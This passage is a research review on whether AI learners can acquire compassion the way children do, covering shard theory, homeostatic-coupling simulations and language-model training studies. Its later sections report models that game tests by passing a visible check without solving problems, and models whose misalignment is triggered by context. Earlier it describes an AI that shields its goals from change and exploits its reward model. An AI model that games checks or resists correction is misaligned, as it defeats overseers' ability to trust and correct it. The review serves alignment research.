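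Byrnes made an exception for the language models of 2025. Pretraining turns what a model has observed directly into what it does. If people in its training text comfort the bereaved, the model will produce comforting words without any reward, whereas a child who sees one person comfort another will do the same only if she wants to. Byrnes therefore took the models' apparent kindness as real but limited evidence that they were not secretly callous. He added that reinforcement learning was becoming a larger part of their training, and that callous behaviour was increasing with it from a low level.

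If he is right, these models support Pope's argument less than they seem to, because they behave kindly mainly by imitating the results of human learning rather than by going through a similar learning process themselves.

Byrnes expects the advantage to disappear if a later kind of AI relies mostly on reinforcement learning, because developers write reward functions in code, not in natural language (*Foom & Doom 2*, 2025). A reward function can count steps, but nobody knows how to write "she is better off" in code. Developers could have a second network judge whether she is better off, but Byrnes thinks the AI would then exploit that network's mistakes.

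He also expects later systems to keep learning by themselves, which leaves developers with a dilemma that he describes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. If the rewards keep changing the AI's desires, it will learn to exploit their flaws. If the changes stop early, its desires will depend on accidents of early training, and it will have to extend old concepts to situations they were never meant for. In Turner's story, the AI makes this choice instead of its developers when it starts to protect its desire for diamonds from further change.

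Byrnes would prefer a reward function modelled on human social drives. He thinks it would have to respond to what the AI is thinking as well as what it does, as his proposed circuit responds to the girl's thoughts about the boy. In April 2025 he had no such function and thought nobody else did. If someone found one, programmers could adjust it, for example by making sympathy stronger and the desire for status weaker than in most people. They would also have to make sure it applied to the right beings. Byrnes warns that an AI might feel compassion for other AIs and none for humans.

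Nobody could predict what such an AI would conclude after long reflection. Byrnes points out that the same is true of the next generation of people, and we entrust the future to them anyway. A critic replied that later generations have so far been able to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, but that powerful AI could make some mistakes permanent.

### Growing up among equals

A commenter on Pope and Turner's 2022 essay objected that human care depends on living among equals. A child who hits her playmates gets hit back or loses her friends. An AI far more capable than the people around it would have little to fear from them. Turner answered that living among equals matters only through the reinforcement it produces. If playmates teach a child kindness by responding well to it and badly to cruelty, trainers could teach an AI the same way without being its equals.

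Turner's answer is right about learning within a lifetime, since a child's social position can change her values only through what she experiences. But playmates respond to a child thousands of times in unplanned situations and usually know when she has hurt them, whereas trainers would have to invent such situations and judge the harm from outside. The lessons would also change if the AI kept learning after people had lost the power to reward or punish it. The answer therefore works best if training stops before then, or if the AI already cares about people enough to protect that concern.

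Byrnes's critic also suggested that, after enough reflection, humans and AIs might both decide to be selfish and to cooperate only with those strong enough to make it worthwhile. Powerful AIs would then cooperate with each other and leave people out. Byrnes replied that cooperation doesn't require compassion. A person who feels compassion wants others to be well whether or not they are useful, and Byrnes doubted that reflection would make him stop feeling it. This reply applies to an AI only if its developers have already found a way to give it compassion.

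### How an artificial learner differs from a child

Each account of care depends on something about children that may not be true of machines.

| | Child | Artificial learner |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Inborn circuits, and cues that have come to predict their rewards | Code or a reward model that developers choose, often based on people's ratings |
| Body and needs | Hunger, pain and comfort from birth | None, unless developers add signals for things like damage or low power |
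| Dependence on others | Needs caregivers for years, and friends after that | Needs people for hardware, power and training, perhaps less as it becomes more capable |
| Order of learning | Concepts and rewards develop together | Most concepts come first, and most rewards later |
| Ability to model the training | None at first, though an older child notices praise and stickers | May know about reinforcement learning before its first reward, and may later be able to change its own training |

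According to shard theory, what a learner comes to value depends most on the order in which it learns things and on whether it can model its own training. The baby came to want juice instead of reward because she had never thought about reward. A network trained on internet text has encountered the idea of reward many times, and Turner's story works only if the network doesn't apply that idea to itself too early. Since reinforcement strengthens only the thoughts that were active, trainers would have to check whether the network was thinking about the person or about its rating when it decided to help.

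Spillover depends on having a body and needs. The girl minds another child's fall because her own falls hurt. A system that has never been hurt has no such value to extend to others, however much it has read about pain. Developers could penalise a robot for damaging its arm, but its world model may not represent this damage and a person's grief as similar.

In Byrnes's account, the source of reward is decisive, because he expects no lasting compassion without something like the inborn social circuit. The body matters too, because he proposes that a child learns to read other people's feelings from her own. Engineers might do without a body by training a detector on people's reports of their feelings, but it would then learn the patterns in what people misreport.

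If care comes from other people's feedback, the learner's dependence on those people matters most. A machine doesn't need parents to make approval rewarding, because developers can use ratings as the reward. The difficulty is that a system that continues to learn after release could discover that it no longer needs people's approval. A model that stops learning at release cannot unlearn what its developers taught it, much as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner kept its lesson because it learned nothing from the caregiver's absence.

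## What experiments with artificial learners show

Researchers have tested a small version of Byrnes's claim that compassion needs a social reward, using simulated creatures that have to keep themselves fed.

### Seeing a need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to look after simulated bodies. Each agent has an energy level and a drive, D, which measures how far that level is from where it should be. Its reward at each step is

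r = β · (D before − D after)

where β is a constant. An agent therefore gets a reward for eating when it is hungry, as a baby does for sugar.

The simplest task imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has all the food, and its partner can only wait. Each one's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and then stays low until that individual gets food. The agent can eat, which sets its own energy to high, or pass the food, which sets its partner's energy to high.

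Yoshida and Man varied whether the agent could see its partner's energy level. They also varied whether the partner's need entered the agent's own drive, which they call coupling:

D = D(own) + 0.5 · D(partner)

Agents without coupling rarely passed the food, even when they could see that the partner was starving, while coupled agents kept both creatures alive. Coupled agents that could see the partner's energy passed food mainly when the partner needed it. Those that could not see it passed food very often, apparently as a precaution.

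An agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If an agent with high energy passes the food, it runs a 10% risk of dropping to low, which raises its drive by about 0.29 on average. An uncoupled agent gets nothing in return. For a coupled agent, feeding a partner with low energy reduces its own drive by half of the partner's 2.95 drop, or about 1.47. Feeding a partner whose energy is already high is worth only about 0.15, so the agent does better to eat.

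Harder tasks gave the same result. In one, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to the other end. In another, both agents roamed a field, and an accident sometimes left one of them unable to move until the other fed it. Uncoupled agents did not learn to rescue each other, even though either might later need rescuing. This is only weak evidence against the view that equals benefit from being kind to each other. Each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents discounted future rewards by 1% a step, so a favour returned 2,000 steps later was worth almost nothing to them.

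In a further experiment, agents had to infer their partner's energy from its face. Each creature's face was five numbers that a fixed random network computed from its energy. The agent learned a decoder that inferred its own energy from its own face, then applied it to its partner's face. Byrnes proposes something similar for children. The table shows the average number of steps for which both creatures survived in the corridor.

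| | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the decoded energy, no coupling | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Understanding the partner made a good deal of difference with coupling but almost none without it. Even a decoder that had learned nothing led to some useful feeding, though not in the simplest task. Yoshida and Man have no firm explanation for this feeding.

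So helping did not appear reliably without coupling. This is only weak evidence for Byrnes's view over Millidge's, because Yoshida and Man gave each agent its own energy and its partner's as separate inputs, so the network could easily tell them apart. A fairer test of Millidge's argument would use a world model with a single representation of hunger for both agents, and record whether the agent shares food early in training and then stops, as Byrnes would predict.

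Coupling also amounts to an innate social drive, because the programmers wrote the partner's need into the reward. It works like Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit with everybody permanently marked as a friend. The experiment shows that such a drive is enough to produce helping in a very simple world, but it doesn't show that people have one. It also doesn't rule out Pope and Turner's cruder rewards. Researchers could test those by rewarding an agent only when its partner's face looks a certain way and seeing whether the agent comes to care about the partner's energy.

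Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with an agent that plans but does not learn. It predicts the results of different sequences of actions and picks the sequence that is best for its own internal state. In a one-step task, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent passes the food once the weight on its partner's distress exceeds about 0.91. Passing the food leaves the agent with 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. When Sanyal gave the agent the wrong information about its partner's energy, it stopped helping.

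Coupling did not always lead to a rescue. In a longer task, when staying alive took little energy, a coupling weight of 0.25 was enough for the agent to carry food to its partner. When Sanyal raised the energy needed, no weight up to 1 was enough. The agent never helped without coupling, but Sanyal acknowledges that the design guarantees this, because information about the partner can affect the plan only through coupling. The study shows in detail how coupling works, but adds little evidence that helping requires it.

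### Inferring altruism from people's play

Yoshida and Man chose a weight of 0.5 for the partner's need. In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues tried to infer such a weight from how people behave. They recruited 300 adults in the United States to play a cooking game. Of these, 190 described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. Each player made onion soup next to another cook, in fact a program, that had much further to walk for onions and kept asking for help. Players could put onions on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left them less time to make soup. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14.

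Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. On a scale where a player's own onions in the pot are worth 1, the inferred reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The rewards inferred from Latino players also favoured sharing more in six new kitchen layouts, without further training.

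The researchers next transferred these values to a game about money. At each step, an agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent. The agent with the Latino group's values gave more often. However, the researchers had specified by hand that "the other cook has an onion" corresponds to "the other agent has money", so the agent did not have to discover what the two situations have in common, which is the hard part of extending care to new cases.

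The weights also don't show why players shared, since a player who felt sorry for the other cook would produce the same data as one who wanted the requests to stop. Sharing didn't lose players any money either, because nobody was paid for soup. The difference between the groups may not be cultural, since 78% of the White players were women, compared with 52% of the Latino players. Oliveira and colleagues did not check whether people who share onions also give away money.

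The method lets developers choose a social drive and give it to the agent ready-made, so it doesn't show how an agent could come to care through simpler rewards. It also doesn't solve Byrnes's problem of writing "she is better off" in code, because the researchers wrote the list of things a reward could depend on, and being better off meant having an onion.

### Shared representations without sympathy

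Millidge's account depends on a network representing its own trouble and somebody else's in a similar way. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for this in small networks. Mirror neurons are brain cells, first found in macaques, that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same.

The networks played Frog in a game where Frog and Toad cross rough ground that drains their energy. A player with no energy gets stuck and delays both. Frog can hop, jump for flies, leap over bad ground, or spend one unit of energy to give Toad two. Wyrick wrote a function that labelled the best move in about six million positions, and the networks learned to predict those labels, without any reward.

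Wyrick closely examined one network, which chose the labelled move 92% of the time. Four of the 17 units in its first layer became more active when either player was in trouble. One of them was at least 14 times as active then as when both players were fine. So a network can develop shared representations of self and other without special encouragement, although this game made that more likely by giving both players the same code when both were in trouble.

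Together, the shared units mainly drove the leap, which gets Frog out of its own trouble. Helping Toad relied on two other pathways. One used only units that responded more strongly to Toad's trouble than to Frog's. The other combined such units with three of the shared ones, and its largest input came from a unit that responded mostly to Toad. Wyrick regards this combined pathway as a working equivalent of feeling another's distress.

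That interpretation goes too far. The network helped Toad because Wyrick had labelled helping as the right move. If the labels had favoured leaving Toad behind, the network might have used the same shared units to recognise when to leave. The result supports Millidge's claim about how networks represent things, but it doesn't show value spreading from the network's own rewards to Toad's, because the network had no rewards of its own.

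In Wyrick's measurements, the overlap between the network's representations of self and other peaked early in training, then declined while the network kept improving. Byrnes would expect this decline, since he thinks learners come to distinguish self from other. Self-other overlap training counters this tendency by pushing the two representations together.

### The same answers, different dispositions

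Language models allow a more direct test of shard theory's claim about credit. If reward strengthens the thinking behind an act, what a model learns from a rewarded answer should depend on what led to it. Likewise, the girl with the toy could learn to care or to show off from being rewarded for the same gift, depending on why she gave it.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained small language models on answers with a deliberate fault. In one case, the answers were programs that passed the one visible test without solving the problem. For some models, the researchers added an instruction to cheat in this way to each problem. All the models trained on the same answers, but those that had seen the instruction cheated less later, when nobody asked them to cheat. The technique also reduced rudeness, agreement with users' mistakes, and reliance on a misleading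 clue in restaurant reviews.

One model learned only from examples of cheating, yet with two of the four instructions tested on it, it solved more programming problems than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on a particular programming language, worked much less well, so the instruction has to account for the cheating.

The rule from the worked example of the girl's helping suggests why. Training a model to copy an answer changes it much as a reward of 1 for that answer would. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of cheating on an ordinary problem and an 88% chance when instructed to cheat. With a learning rate of 1, five examples of cheating without the instruction raise its chance of cheating on an ordinary problem to 73%. Five examples with the instruction raise that chance only to 17%, because the instruction already predicts most of the cheating and part of the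 remaining learning goes to the instruction. Kamin's result with rats has a similar explanation.

The same reasoning predicts that the instructions that bring out the fault most strongly before training will work best. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in four of five comparisons, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, so there was nothing to compare. The technique is also sensitive to wording. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

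In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, programming problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated 28% of the time. They then deleted the encouragement to cheat and trained the model on only the honest solutions. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated more than before training. When they left the encouragement in place, training on the same honest solutions made it cheat less.

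The solutions came with written reasoning, in which the model mentioned the tests in half of the examples and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. In one example, it considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests before settling on the correct logic.

Turner considers the result a success for the view of reward that he and Pope have held since 2022, which led him to suggest the experiment. The result is therefore better evidence for that view than the facts about altruism that they explained in hindsight, although Turner says his prediction was not very precise. One commenter objected that many people would have guessed the result from a description of the set-up.

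Another commenter raised the more serious problem that the model had learned to reproduce the reasoning as well as the solutions, so it naturally reasoned that way more often. Shard theory also makes a claim about the hidden computation that produces an answer. Training favours whatever change most easily makes the desired text more likely, and that change need not strengthen the computation that originally produced the text. Training on the solutions without the reasoning would help to tell these possibilities apart. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, but the three had not done it.

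The effect also depended on the model. After training on the same examples, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less. But all three cheated more than they did when the encouragement was left in during training. The training set had only 146 examples, all from one kind of task.

### Dispositions that wait for their context

Inoculation can also leave a fault in place but link it to particular circumstances. Models trained to write insecure code for unsuspecting users often start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Earlier work found that this does not happen if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code for teaching.

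Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisited this result in *Conditional misalignment*. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples behaved well on ordinary questions. When the researchers worded the same questions like a teacher's request, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise contrary to what the developers wanted. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using prompts that asked for wrong answers. They then gave the model the same instruction and asked it about other things. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 21.6% of the time when a different model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time when it had written them itself. The lower figure may be the better guide for reinforcement learning, where models usually learn from their own answers.

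Mixing in harmless examples did not remove the misalignment either. GPT-4o models trained on one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths harmless conversation gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate rose to 22.3%.

Shards are supposed to depend on context in the same way. An AI trained to be kind in conversations with distressed users might therefore be kind only in similar conversations, much as people feel more for a child they can see. Testers who used only such conversations would not notice this limit.

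In all three studies, the researchers chose the answers and trained the models to copy them. Reinforcement learning may behave differently, because the learner has to produce a good answer before training can strengthen it. The studies also concern faults such as cheating and malice, so it is an open question whether an instruction can explain away kindness in the same way. If it can, telling a model during training that it should comfort people because its instructions require it might make it less inclined to comfort them unprompted.

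### Taking the reward away

If ordinary rewards can build lasting care, an agent that has learned to help should keep helping after the rewards stop, even when helping leaves it worse off and the situation is new. Yoshida and Man did not test this, because their agents' reward included the partner's need throughout. Sanyal's agent stopped helping as soon as the coupling was gone, but it had never learned anything that could have lasted without the coupling. The language models kept their dispositions after training, but by then there was nothing to weaken them.

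Rong and Kleiman-Weiner came closest, and their learner kept helping only when it had a learned substitute for the caregiver's rewards. This counts against the idea that reward alone is enough. But their learner started with no concept of what another player might want, whereas the robot in Turner's diamond story can recognise a diamond before its first reward.

A better test would start with an agent that can already predict what others want and how they will feel. Researchers would reward it for relieving a partner's distress, then stop those rewards while continuing to reward it for meeting its own needs. At that point, one copy of the agent would stop learning and another would keep learning. Researchers would then test both copies in a place where the agent had never helped anyone. The partner would want something new, and helping would use up the agent's own food.

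The copy that stopped learning would show whether the agent had learned to value the partner's welfare or had only learned a routine. The copy that kept learning would show whether that value lasts. For comparison, a third agent would learn to push blocks onto a marked square for the same rewards, which would then be removed in the same way. Byrnes would expect helping to fade about as fast as block-pushing. If helping lasted much longer, even though the two behaviors had been equally strong and took as much effort to keep up, he would have to explain what was sustaining helping without a social reward.
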